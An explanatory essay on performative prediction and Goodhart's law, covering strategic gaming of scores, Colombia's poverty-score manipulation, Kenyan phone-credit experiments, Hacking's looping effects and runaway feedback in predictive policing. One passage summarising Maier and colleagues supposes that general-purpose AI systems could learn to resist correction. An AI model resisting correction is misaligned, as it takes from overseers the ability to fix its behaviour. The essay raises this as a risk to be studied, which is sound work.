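Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had already studied this problem for ρ below 1, using gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps down the slope of the loss. Under greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after every step. Under lazy deployment, the developer takes many steps on data collected while the current model is deployed before releasing the next one. Both reach the stable point, and collecting more data between releases reduces the number of releases needed. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally worked better when the population reacted weakly, and lazy deployment when it reacted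 strongly.

For a convex loss and any D(θ), Farina and Perdomo give a method that finds a δ-stable mixture in about d log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. The method starts with all possible models. In each round, the institution deploys a model from the remaining region and uses the new data to estimate the slope of the loss there. The slope shows in which direction other models would fit those data better, and the method discards the models on the other side. Eventually the remaining region is too small to contain a model that would clearly beat every deployed model on the data from that model's deployment. The method then assigns each deployed model a probability, without further deployments, so that no single model would clearly beat the mixture on average.

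With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, d log(1/δ) is about 70. The guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss requires deployments in proportion to 1/δ², which is a million here. Both figures leave out constants, but the difference is large enough to matter to a lender with a simple scorecard. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for very fine tolerances, no method can do much better than d log(1/δ) in the worst case. The saving disappears with a billion parameters, because d log(1/δ) is then in the billions.

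### From a mixture back to one model

If ρ is at most 1, an institution can average the parameters of a suitable mixture instead of drawing a model at random. Averaging an ordinary stable mixture may not give a stable model. In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, model θ produces a data point at 2θ/3 and the loss is half the squared error, so ρ is 2/3 and the only stable model is θ = 0. A mixture with weight 1/4 on θ = 0 and 3/4 on θ = 1 is exactly stable, but its average, θ = 0.75, produces a data point at 0.5 and so isn't stable.

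The mixture has to satisfy a stricter condition, based on slopes instead of losses. Nudging every model in the mixture towards any single alternative, while keeping each model's data fixed, must not start to lower the average loss. In the example, nudging both models towards zero lowers the loss of θ = 1 and leaves the other model's loss unchanged, so the condition fails. Farina and Perdomo's few-deployment method can produce mixtures that meet this condition to within δ, and they prove that the average of such a mixture is a δ-stable model whenever ρ is at most 1.

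The result covers ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate for ever. It also avoids the many deployments that plain retraining needs when ρ is just below 1, because the number required no longer depends on 1/(1 − ρ).

### Populations that remember

So far the data have depended only on the model now in use. But a listener's taste may reflect years of a music service's recommendations, and borrowers may go on following advice about a credit score that the bank has since replaced. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed a simple way to represent this in 2022, in which each round's data combine the previous round's with the response to the new model:

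D<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α)D<sub>t−1</sub> + αD(θ<sub>t</sub>).

The smaller α is, the longer the population's memory. In the coin example, memory makes retraining settle more slowly. If α is one half, each round leaves 60 per cent of the distance to the stable point, compared with 20 per cent without memory. In the trip example, however, memory can stop the swings. When ε is 1.2, the swings grow without memory. But if α is one half and both the past trips and the current forecast are 40 minutes, the next two forecasts are 29 and 30.1 minutes.

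Farina and Perdomo extend the no-regret guarantee to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models, and to several institutions whose models affect one another's data. When the data depend on past models, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models used, and no longer to a mixture that an institution could deploy again. It means that, on average, no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually occurred. This comparison leaves out the data that another model would have produced if the institution had used it from the start. A music service could therefore meet the guarantee even if a different model, used from the start, would have left its listeners with tastes that were easier to predict.

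## Why does a measured category lose its meaning once decisions depend on it?

Retraining can settle on a model that predicts very little, because the signs it relies on no longer track the category. Economists and social scientists knew about this problem long before machine learning. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came two decades later.

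In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This claim is broader than Goodhart's law, which covers only the loss of information. One of Campbell's examples was school testing. Achievement tests can show how much pupils know if teachers teach as they normally would. Once high scores become the aim of teaching, the scores show less about what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse too.

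### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that neither man stated his law formally, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can cause such a collapse. In each, somebody pursues a goal, G, through a measurable proxy, M.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so choosing cases with a high M also favors those with lucky errors. Suppose exam scores are the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. Candidates who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless in this example because the highest scorers are still the best choice.

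The extremal variant arises when selection reaches a range where the proxy and the goal are related differently than in the range already observed. A developer may have fitted a straight line to a curve that looked straight in the available data. Or the relationship may change, as when wind exceeds the range of an instrument and the readings no longer indicate how much damage to expect.

In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. A teacher can cause a similar failure by drilling pupils in test technique. Scores on two tests may both rise, but a pupil's score on one then becomes a weaker predictor of her score on the other.

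The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures can happen in a population that doesn't react, because they arise when the decision-maker picks an unusual part of it. A bank can reduce extremal errors by collecting data on the unusual cases. Causal and adversarial failures are performative, so new data may go out of date as soon as the bank acts on it.

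### When applicants know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models the adversarial case as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first, publishing a classifier that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the classifier and can change features x into x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and does so if acceptance is worth more than that cost. Jury wants the verdict on the changed features to match the true label of the original ones, so it chooses a classifier that accounts for how Contestant will respond. In a second version, Jury has to learn the true labels from a limited set of examples.

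A measurement can stay informative even when people game it. Suppose a lender considers people with at least $500 in savings creditworthy, and any applicant can borrow up to $100 from friends on the day the lender checks. A $500 cutoff would admit people with only $400 of their own, so the lender can raise it to $600. This admits exactly the people the lender wants, although some of them now have to borrow to qualify. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold rule is optimal for a special class of cost functions. For general costs, they showed that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

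The lender's cutoff works because all applicants are equally good at gaming it. If half of them can borrow $200 and the other half nothing, a balance of $600 may belong to someone with $600 or someone with $400, and no cutoff is right for both groups. Earlier work in economics calls this "muddling", and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) builds on that work. In the paper's model, if everyone is equally able to game a rule, behaviour shifts uniformly and predictions get no worse, though people may spend a great deal on gaming. If ability differs, the measure partly reflects who is good at gaming.

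Manipulation can improve predictions when the people who find it easiest are the ones the institution is looking for. For example, if loan applicants inflate their savings by borrowing from friends, and friends lend only to people who repay them, the borrowed savings are evidence of creditworthiness.

### Faking a sign and earning it

In the Jury and Contestant game, the true label depends only on the original features, so Contestant can game the classifier but can't improve. Real borrowers can game a classifier by hiding a debt or improve by paying it off.

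The two responses can look the same in the data. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are creditworthy, and a sign of creditworthiness is wrong for 5 per cent of each group, so 475 creditworthy applicants and 25 of the others show it. The table compares two changes. In one, 40 per cent of the uncreditworthy applicants without the sign learn to fake it. In the other, 40 per cent of all the uncreditworthy applicants become creditworthy and show the sign as often as other creditworthy people.

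| | Applicants with the sign | Creditworthy applicants among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Some fake the sign | 690 | 475 | 69% |
| Some become creditworthy | 680 | 665 | 98% |

Whether applicants fake the sign or really improve, it becomes more common, rising from 50 per cent of applicants to 68 or 69 per cent, so the lender can't tell from its frequency which has happened. Faking changes only the evidence about applicants, while real improvement moves them into the category of good risks. The lender could tell the difference from repayment records, because 31 per cent of people with the sign are poor risks if applicants are faking it, compared with 2 per cent if they are improving. But those records arrive only after the lender has made the loans.

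Retraining may not solve the problem. If the lender requires a 90 per cent chance that an applicant is creditworthy, it will stop accepting the sign once it discovers that people are faking it, and 475 creditworthy people will lose their loans. The people who were faking the sign will then have nothing to gain from it and will stop, so the lender will go back to using the sign and the cycle can start over.

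A lender could instead choose signs that people can get only by becoming more likely to repay, but such signs are hard to find because people can usually get a sign in more than one way. The lender could also combine several signs that are hard to fake all at once. This is one attraction of "natural latents", hidden variables that can be inferred separately from different parts of the world.

### A poverty score in Colombia

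In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits. Municipal officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and household members, and a formula turned the answers into a number from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality did its own interviews and processed the answers.

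Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003, covering roughly 40 per cent of Colombia's population. At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held more interviews around elections. Municipal officials learned the scoring formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at the cutoff of 47, with many more families just below it than just above.

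Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 per cent had scores below 47, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. In most records the score matched the answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. But in a few municipalities, many families had a score of zero, which the answers could not have produced.

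Neither rising poverty in Colombia nor officials getting better at finding the poor seems to explain the break in the scores. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from separate household surveys, which had no effect on benefits, and found no break at 47. They also checked how many interviews officials held in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and the numbers stayed roughly constant. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer and an extra vote was worth more to the incumbent. It appears to have been smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, but these are correlations between municipalities and don't show who altered a given record.

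The evidence is strong that people responded deliberately to the formula, because the break appeared after its release and at the one score where a small change in the answers could decide eligibility. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the published version of the study, put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. The score also became less useful to researchers. Families just above and just below a cutoff are normally so similar that comparing them shows the effect of a benefit, but in Colombia those just below now included families whose answers somebody had changed.

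Much of the gaming seems to have come from local officials rather than families, though some people reportedly hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. This makes the problem harder to fix by adding more poverty indicators. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Niehaus and others that extra indicators can make benefits less well targeted if the officials who apply them are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

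### Scoring that anticipates manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to know whether a rule could stay accurate even if people knew exactly how it worked. Suppose that a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, x, and that a person's natural level of it is x₀. Moving away from that level costs (c/2)(x − x₀)², so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The person gains most by choosing

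x = x₀ + β/c.

If a rule pays 10 shillings per text message and c is 2, for instance, she sends five more texts than usual. If it pays 10 shillings per phone call and c is 10, she makes only one extra call. An ordinary regression chooses the β that fits best at x₀. The "strategy-robust" rule minimises the error at the level people will choose once the rule is in force:

min<sub>α,β</sub> E[(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²].

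This is the performative risk of a linear rule, with estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate replacing the distribution map. If those estimates are right, the best rule is performatively optimal. It gives less weight to behaviour that people can change easily. LASSO, a common form of regression that discards weak predictors, may instead keep an easily faked behaviour that predicted well in the original data and discard one that is harder to fake.

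Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people reacted to it and almost 4,000 afterwards. Retraining on only the latest data made the rule alternate between high and low weights on the easiest behaviour to change. Retraining on all past data reduced the error to 8.4 in the second round and 2.1 in the hundredth, but it took about a thousand published rules to approach the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved at once. However, if nobody had manipulated their behaviour, the robust rule's error would have been 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the regression.

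The researchers then tested the idea on 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to set credit limits and borrowers have learned which habits raise them. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments, the researchers assigned each person a treatment every week and invited them to a "challenge". Some challenges paid people for a single behaviour, such as making more calls, so that the researchers could measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, texts were easier than calls, and average call length was easier than the variation in call length.

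Other challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. A week of unusual phone use does not raise anyone's income, so these challenges were a fairly clean test of gaming without real improvement. The app scored some participants with a LASSO rule and others with a robust one, and the researchers varied how much they revealed about the rule.

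A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports that revealing the rule reduced performance by 23 per cent for standard rules but only 9.3 per cent for robust ones. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Still, the robust rules were more accurate on average, which is good evidence that a measure can keep much of its meaning when people know how it works.

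It is less certain that the method would work as well for real loans. Average weekly payments in the experiment were similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya, but real borrowers have longer to learn. They can also become more or less likely to repay, and the model leaves out behaviour that changes the outcome itself. A lender would also need to repeat the experiments if manipulation became easier, for example because of an app that sends the extra texts.

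### Does every proxy eventually fail?

The Kenyan results concern a proxy that people game. A more general argument is that optimising any proxy hard enough will do harm, even if nobody games it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's (2020) version of this argument. In their model, resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the many features of the world that matter.

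1. Suppose that the proxy is as high as it can go, but some uncounted feature is still above its minimum.
2. Reducing that feature a little leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources.
3. Spending those resources on a counted feature raises the proxy, which contradicts the first step.

Fully optimising a measure pushes every feature the measure doesn't count to its minimum. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will end up putting no effort into making them original or significant.

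Maximising a proxy doesn't always leave the true value lower than it was at the start. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of the world is happiness (x) plus beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if both started at 3 (a total of 6), but a gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4). In other cases, the same choice maximises both the proxy and the true value.

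The strong claim is therefore false without a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one, but Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if the uncounted features can fall far enough, and that it rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. He instead suggests "Actual Balance", which holds if some uncounted feature is now above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they are today.

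Neth finds the condition plausible when the proxy leaves out something important, which is often why people argue about a proxy. But his result applies only in the long run, and it doesn't show how long a proxy remains useful. He suggests optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. He concedes that this requires some way to notice the decline, which may be slow or have another cause.

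Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think that waiting for a decline is too dangerous with general-purpose AI systems, which could learn to resist correction, so they want developers to limit optimisation in advance. Their argument relies on recent mathematical work on the gap between a proxy and a goal, particularly how often that gap is extremely large. Harder optimisation continues to help if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, but it may stop helping or do harm if extreme gaps are more common.

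For example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 exam candidates are of average ability but get full marks because they bought the answers, and that nobody else cheats or gets full marks. A university that admits the top 1,000 gets mostly able students, since only 10 of them cheated, but one that admits only the top 10 gets only the candidates who cheated.

Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a training objective leaves many of them out. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the mathematical results cover particular families of distributions and, as they accept, nobody can measure the gap for a real system. Not being able to measure the gap is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that extreme gaps are common. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave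 a safety margin, but developers can't tell how large that margin needs to be without knowing where the danger begins.

Neither argument models people who respond to the proxy. Neth leaves out strategic behaviour, and Maier and colleagues set performativity aside because they consider the research too preliminary. In Colombia, the central government published a cutoff score for health insurance, and the pressure on the score came from people who wanted families below the cutoff. Limiting the government's own optimisation would not have protected the score, because the government was not optimising it. Reducing the subsidy gradually as scores rose might have helped, because a single point would have been worth much less.

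## How do people change when a system classifies them?

In Colombia, a family could receive a lower poverty score without becoming poorer or thinking of itself differently. Other classifications change how people see themselves and behave. A patient who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may reinterpret her past, join a support group and develop symptoms she did not have before. If enough patients do the same, psychiatrists may have to rewrite the diagnosis. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect and describes the people in such categories as "moving targets".

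### The steps of the loop

Hacking began this work in 1983. His essay "Making Up People" (1986) argued that a new scientific classification can create a new way to be a person. "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995) added the return journey, in which the changed people no longer fit the classification. Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks the process into steps:

1. Somebody introduces a concept and a name for it.
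2. Experts or officials apply the name to certain people and treat them accordingly.
3. Some of those people come to identify with the category, consciously or not.
4. They grow more distinct from other people and often acquire new characteristics.
5. Experts come to associate the category with those characteristics, and revise their concept of it or their beliefs about it.

The experts then apply the revised category, and the process can start again. Someone whom the authorities class as a child abuser may instead reject the label and change his behaviour to escape it. The category then loses a member but may keep its meaning. People outside the category can also change it. Khalidi imagines campaigners who persuade the public to count child prostitution as child abuse, which would change the concept even if no abuser had reacted to being classified.

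Hacking stresses that names alone don't change people. His framework has five elements: the classification, the people classified, the institutions that deal with them, the experts, and whatever passes for knowledge about the people at the time. Beliefs that later turn out to be badly wrong can change people as much as true ones.

For some years Ian Hacking used the term "interactive kinds" for categories whose members change in response to being classified. He contrasted them with "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. By 2007 he had given up the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class, though he still held that classifications and people interact.

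### Multiple personality

Hacking's first worked example was multiple personality disorder. Around 1970, a few sensational cases appeared that resembled ones from a century earlier, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Having many personalities became part of the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more. The experts also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood that the patient had repressed, and patients began to recover memories of it.

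Clinics, a professional society, weekend training courses and television talk shows spread the description of multiple personality. In 1983, Hacking said confidently that people with multiple personalities would never have their own bars the way gay people did, but in 1991 he visited such a bar. After psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have wholly separate personalities, patients stopped having them.

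A rise in diagnoses doesn't prove that people have changed, because doctors may previously have overlooked the condition. Hacking therefore separates two claims. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think earlier patients went unrecognised, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second is that nobody lived as a multiple among friends, family and employers in 1955, but people did in 1985. Believers and sceptics can both accept the second claim, and the looping effect depends only on that one.

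The growing number of personalities per patient is better evidence than the number of patients, because finding overlooked cases would not in itself raise the number per patient. But therapists who looked harder may also have counted more generously. Hacking recalls a sceptical doctor in Ontario who asked such a patient for her health insurance card and told her that he would treat only the person named on it. He thinks she would very probably have become a different kind of person under a therapist who believed in the diagnosis. The whole account depends on comparisons like this one, which a single history can't test.

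Rising autism rates are easy to misread. An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children in every 10,000, and by 2007 researchers were citing rates ten times as high. Hacking attributes part of the rise to more alert schools and health services, and part to a wider definition that replaced a few core symptoms with a spectrum, both of which could raise the rate without any change in the children.

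### Dogs, bacteria and awareness

Khalidi objects that the same loop occurs outside human life. About 15,000 years ago, people distinguished tamer wolves from wilder ones and, deliberately or not, bred from the tamer ones. The descendants became a new kind of animal, and later breeding produced varieties such as the golden retriever, so people had to revise their classification.

Hacking had considered a similar case in 1986. Doctors classify the tuberculosis bacillus as harmful and vaccinate against it, but he said that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that the same is true of multiple personality, since a term in a textbook affects nobody until therapists act on it. Hacking's other defence was that microbes adapt without being aware of what people are doing to them. But some of his own examples don't require awareness either. He accepted that refugees who speak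 no English can acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because officials treat them as such.

Awareness does make the loop faster. A patient can respond to a diagnosis within weeks, whereas turning wolves into dogs took many generations. Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, finds a further difference. She agrees that a loop can run without awareness, but argues that people can change a category in two ways that dogs and bacteria cannot:

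- They can be mistaken about themselves. An autistic woman who would not mind a change of routine may believe that autistic people do, and so keep strictly to hers. Observers may then count her behaviour as typical of autism.
- They can pretend. Some autistic girls hide the signs at school, and members of persecuted groups may conceal who they are.

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, quotes the philosopher Rachel Cooper's reply to arguments of this type. Cooper points out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and argues that a mechanism found only in people likewise need not make human categories fundamentally different. That seems right as metaphysics, but it matters less for predicting human behaviour, because mistakes and pretence corrupt the evidence in ways that breeding does not.

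### How often does the loop close?

Tsou's main objection is that Hacking conflated classificatory feedback with looping effects. Classificatory feedback is any change in people that results from classifying them, and almost any classification causes some. A looping effect occurs only when many people change in the same way, and in a respect that forces experts to revise the category. An HIV diagnosis, for example, can bring stress and stigma, but neither changes what HIV is or how doctors test for it.

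Depression is a less clear case. A large international study found a common core of symptoms, including sadness, joylessness and lack of energy. But patients in China more often report headaches and dizziness, while those in Western countries more often report guilt. Tsou suggests that looping can create cultural subtypes like these around a stable biological condition. The differences might also have causes unrelated to diagnosis, and the core may look stable partly because it is described so generally.

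Tsou also gives an example of looping in botany. After governments classified marijuana as an illegal drug, growers moved to hidden sites and bred far stronger strains. Botanists have had to fit the new varieties into their classifications, and they disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

Hacking was therefore wrong to claim that human categories are always changing and that only human categories change. The loop still describes particular cases. Tsou expects it mainly where a category tracks social properties rather than biological ones, as he thinks multiple personality did. If he is right, many of the categories that institutions try to predict are exposed to it, because rules and conduct define a "defaulter" or a "good employee" and no underlying biology keeps the definition stable.

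### What the formal theory keeps fixed

Performative prediction and the looping effect both describe a cycle of action and revision, but what gets revised is different.

| | Performative prediction | Looping effect |
|---|---|---|
| What people respond to | A deployed model, θ | A category and the experts, institutions and beliefs around it |
| What changes | The distribution of features and outcomes, D(θ) | Behaviour, experience and self-understanding |
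| What the institution revises | The model's parameters | The category's description or definition |
| What stays fixed | The labels, their meaning and the loss | Possibly nothing |
| Where the cycle can stop | At a performatively stable model | At a category that its members no longer give experts reason to revise |

Part of the multiple personality story fits the formal theory. Suppose, using invented figures, that patients show an average of 1.7 personalities plus 0.9 for each one their therapists expect. If therapists expect two, they find 3.5. If they then expect 3.5, they find 4.85, and the numbers eventually settle at 17. This is ordinary retraining, and the theory applies because "number of personalities" means the same thing throughout.

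The theory has difficulty when psychiatrists change what counts as a case, as it does with the bank that redefined default from 90 days late to 60. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers pay at least 90 days late, another 60 pay between 60 and 89 days late, and the bank forecasts the same risk for everyone. The best forecast is 10 per cent under the old rule and 16 per cent under the new one. With these forecasts, the expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.134, so prediction appears to have got worse even though no borrower has changed.

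To follow such a change, a formal model would first have to describe people in more detail than their labels do. Let s be a person's full condition, such as the exact number of days late, and let c be the rule that turns s into a label. People may react to the definition as well as the model, so the distribution map becomes D(θ, c), and the performative risk becomes

R(θ, c) = E<sub>s∼D(θ, c)</sub> [ℓ((x(s), c(s)); θ)],

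where x(s) stands for the features that the model can see. The formal model would also need a revision rule, U, which gives the next definition from the present one and the people it has produced:

c<sub>t+1</sub> = U(c<sub>t</sub>, D(θ<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>)).

The cycle now stops only at a pair, a model that retraining leaves alone and a definition that revision leaves alone.

U can't just pick the definition with the lowest loss, because a bank could then define default as a payment 100 years late and predict perfectly that nobody will default. The revision has to serve some purpose that the label doesn't define, such as limiting the money the bank loses. The bank could also use that purpose to compare the 60-day and 90-day rules fairly.

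The model would also need to include people's beliefs about the category. Allen distinguishes the traits members of a category actually have from its stereotype, the descriptions people associate with it. People act on the stereotype, so two clinics with identical models and definitions could end up with different kinds of patients if only one had been on television.

Writing down U would be feasible for a bank with published rules but much harder for psychiatry. Hacking saw no reason to expect any two cases of "making up people" to develop in the same way, so a general theorem about when definitions settle is unlikely.

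### Labels that people never see

A psychiatric diagnosis has a name, and someone usually explains it to the patient, but a person classified by a machine learning model may not know what the label is, or even that it exists. Whether the looping effect still applies depends on how the classification influences the person.

Some loops depend on how the person understands herself. She has to learn the label and roughly what it means, but needn't know how the model arrived at it. Other loops depend only on how people treat her. Allen's example is an autistic child who does not speak and may not understand his diagnosis. The diagnosis can still change him, because adults behave differently towards him and may send him to a special school. Hidden machine labels work in this way, and are more like dog breeding than multiple personality.

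A music service might privately tag a listener as a fan of sad songs and play her more of them. The tag is then partly self-fulfilling, even though she doesn't know about it. If the service also tells her that she is a "melancholic listener", she may adopt the description and look for sad music elsewhere, or resent it and switch to dance music. A competing service could see the effects of what she believes about herself even if it never classified her.

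Participants in the Kenyan phone experiment knew their machine labels and acted on them, but they were pretending for a reward, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone came to believe their label. A service could separate the effect of learning a label from the effect of being treated according to it by randomizing the two independently. Any change in users who learn their label but get the ordinary service must come from self-understanding. Some of the labels would have to be assigned at random, because people with an accurate label might have behaved that way anyway.

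Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, worry that as machine learning systems become common, identity categories that would have kept changing may become fixed. They describe human identity as "autopoiesis", a biologists' term for a network of processes that keeps reproducing itself, as a living cell does. People form identities by using them with one another, and each use can alter the identity a little. A machine learning model, on their account, applies the categories in its training data and gives people no way to respond.

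Bob, one of the characters Lu and colleagues invent, looks only for men on a dating app but calls himself heterosexual in a workplace survey because he prefers not to disclose his sexuality at the office. A system that merged the two records and assumed one fixed answer would have to treat one of them as an error. It might also reveal to his employer's insurer what he had chosen not to say at work, so a more accurate model of his identity might not be in his interest. Lu and colleagues question whether today's systems should understand identity better, given the commercial aims of the companies that build them.

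Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure whether any category has drifted more slowly because of machine learning. They also understate what retraining can do. A retrained model learns from people's new behaviour, but it sorts them into the same list of labels. In Tsou's terms, a fixed list allows classificatory feedback but blocks the looping effect until a developer edits the list. Meanwhile, people can keep changing, and the labels will fit them less and less well.

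Some systems change their categories without anyone deciding to redefine them. Clustering algorithms, for example, group similar cases without being given labels. Lu and colleagues mention a robotics project that clusters people's demonstrations of a task into a few types, so that a robot can adapt to its human partner. If the developers repeated the clustering after people had got used to the robot, the types could come out differently, and "type 3" might describe a different group of people than before.

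## What do predictors in policing, medicine and schools do to the records they learn from?

Even when a label keeps its meaning, a model can learn it only from recorded cases, and earlier predictions often determine which cases enter the record. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If its model wrongly rates a group of applicants as bad risks, the bank rejects them and never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake. The next model then trains on records that leave the group out.

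Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, distinguish this loop from one in which the decision changes the outcome itself. One of their examples is a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care to prevent it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients of a certain type return without the extra care and 15 return with it. If the records leave out the care, the next model trained on them will estimate these patients' risk at 15 per cent. The hospital may then stop the extra care, and 30 of every 100 will return, because the estimate was right only for patients who received it.

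### Patrols and recorded crime

Police learn of some crimes from residents and discover others on patrol. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to direct patrols, so officers discover more crime in the places where the software already predicts it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

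Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. The officer now spends two-thirds of the days in A and, because crime is equally common, makes two-thirds of the discoveries there. The new records match the old proportion, so it has no tendency to return to one half. Chance can still move it, but by less and less. The third ball changes the proportion by 17 percentage points, while the thousandth changes it by at most a tenth of a point. The urn therefore settles close to the proportion that chance produced early on.

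The long-run proportion is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one district or the other will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With 30 red balls and 10 black, A's long-run share is 75 per cent on average, although A has no more crime than B.

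Ensign and colleagues prove that if crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4 per cent of the visits. But when patrols are split evenly, B already accounts for 52.4 per cent of discoveries. Giving B that share of patrols raises its share of discoveries to 54.8 per cent, and both shares keep rising as each new split follows the latest discoveries.

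The limit described in the proof may take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and chance is left aside, the police would have to record more than three billion crimes in A before B received nine-tenths of the patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck and the starting numbers matter far more than a one-point difference in crime. The process is faster if the system discards old records, because each new one then counts for more. In a simulation with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1 per cent per round. Over 1,000 days, the simulation reached a a point where all patrols went to the busier of two districts, although the crime rates justified sending only 56.7 per cent there.

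Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how much residents report, which Ensign and colleagues regard as generous.

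A police department can correct for uneven patrols by discarding a share of each district's recorded discoveries equal to the share of patrol time spent there. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in district A and 10 per cent in district B, the department drops 90 per cent of the discoveries in A and 10 per cent of those in B. With equal crime, the two districts then contribute equal numbers of records. The department can do this without changing the software, because only the input data changes. But the correction works only if a patrol is equally likely to detect a given crime in either district. If officers stop and search more people in A, they will find more crime there per visit, and the correction will not remove that bias.

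### The Oakland simulation

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland police records of drug crime into the published algorithm of PredPol, a predictive policing company. They compared its output with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys and the city's demographics. In the police records, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard already had 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

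According to the American Mathematical Society's summary of the results, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people who were neither Black nor white at one and a half times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups, and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15 per cent. The disparities in targeting came from the existing records, before any feedback. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would lead to extra arrests, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

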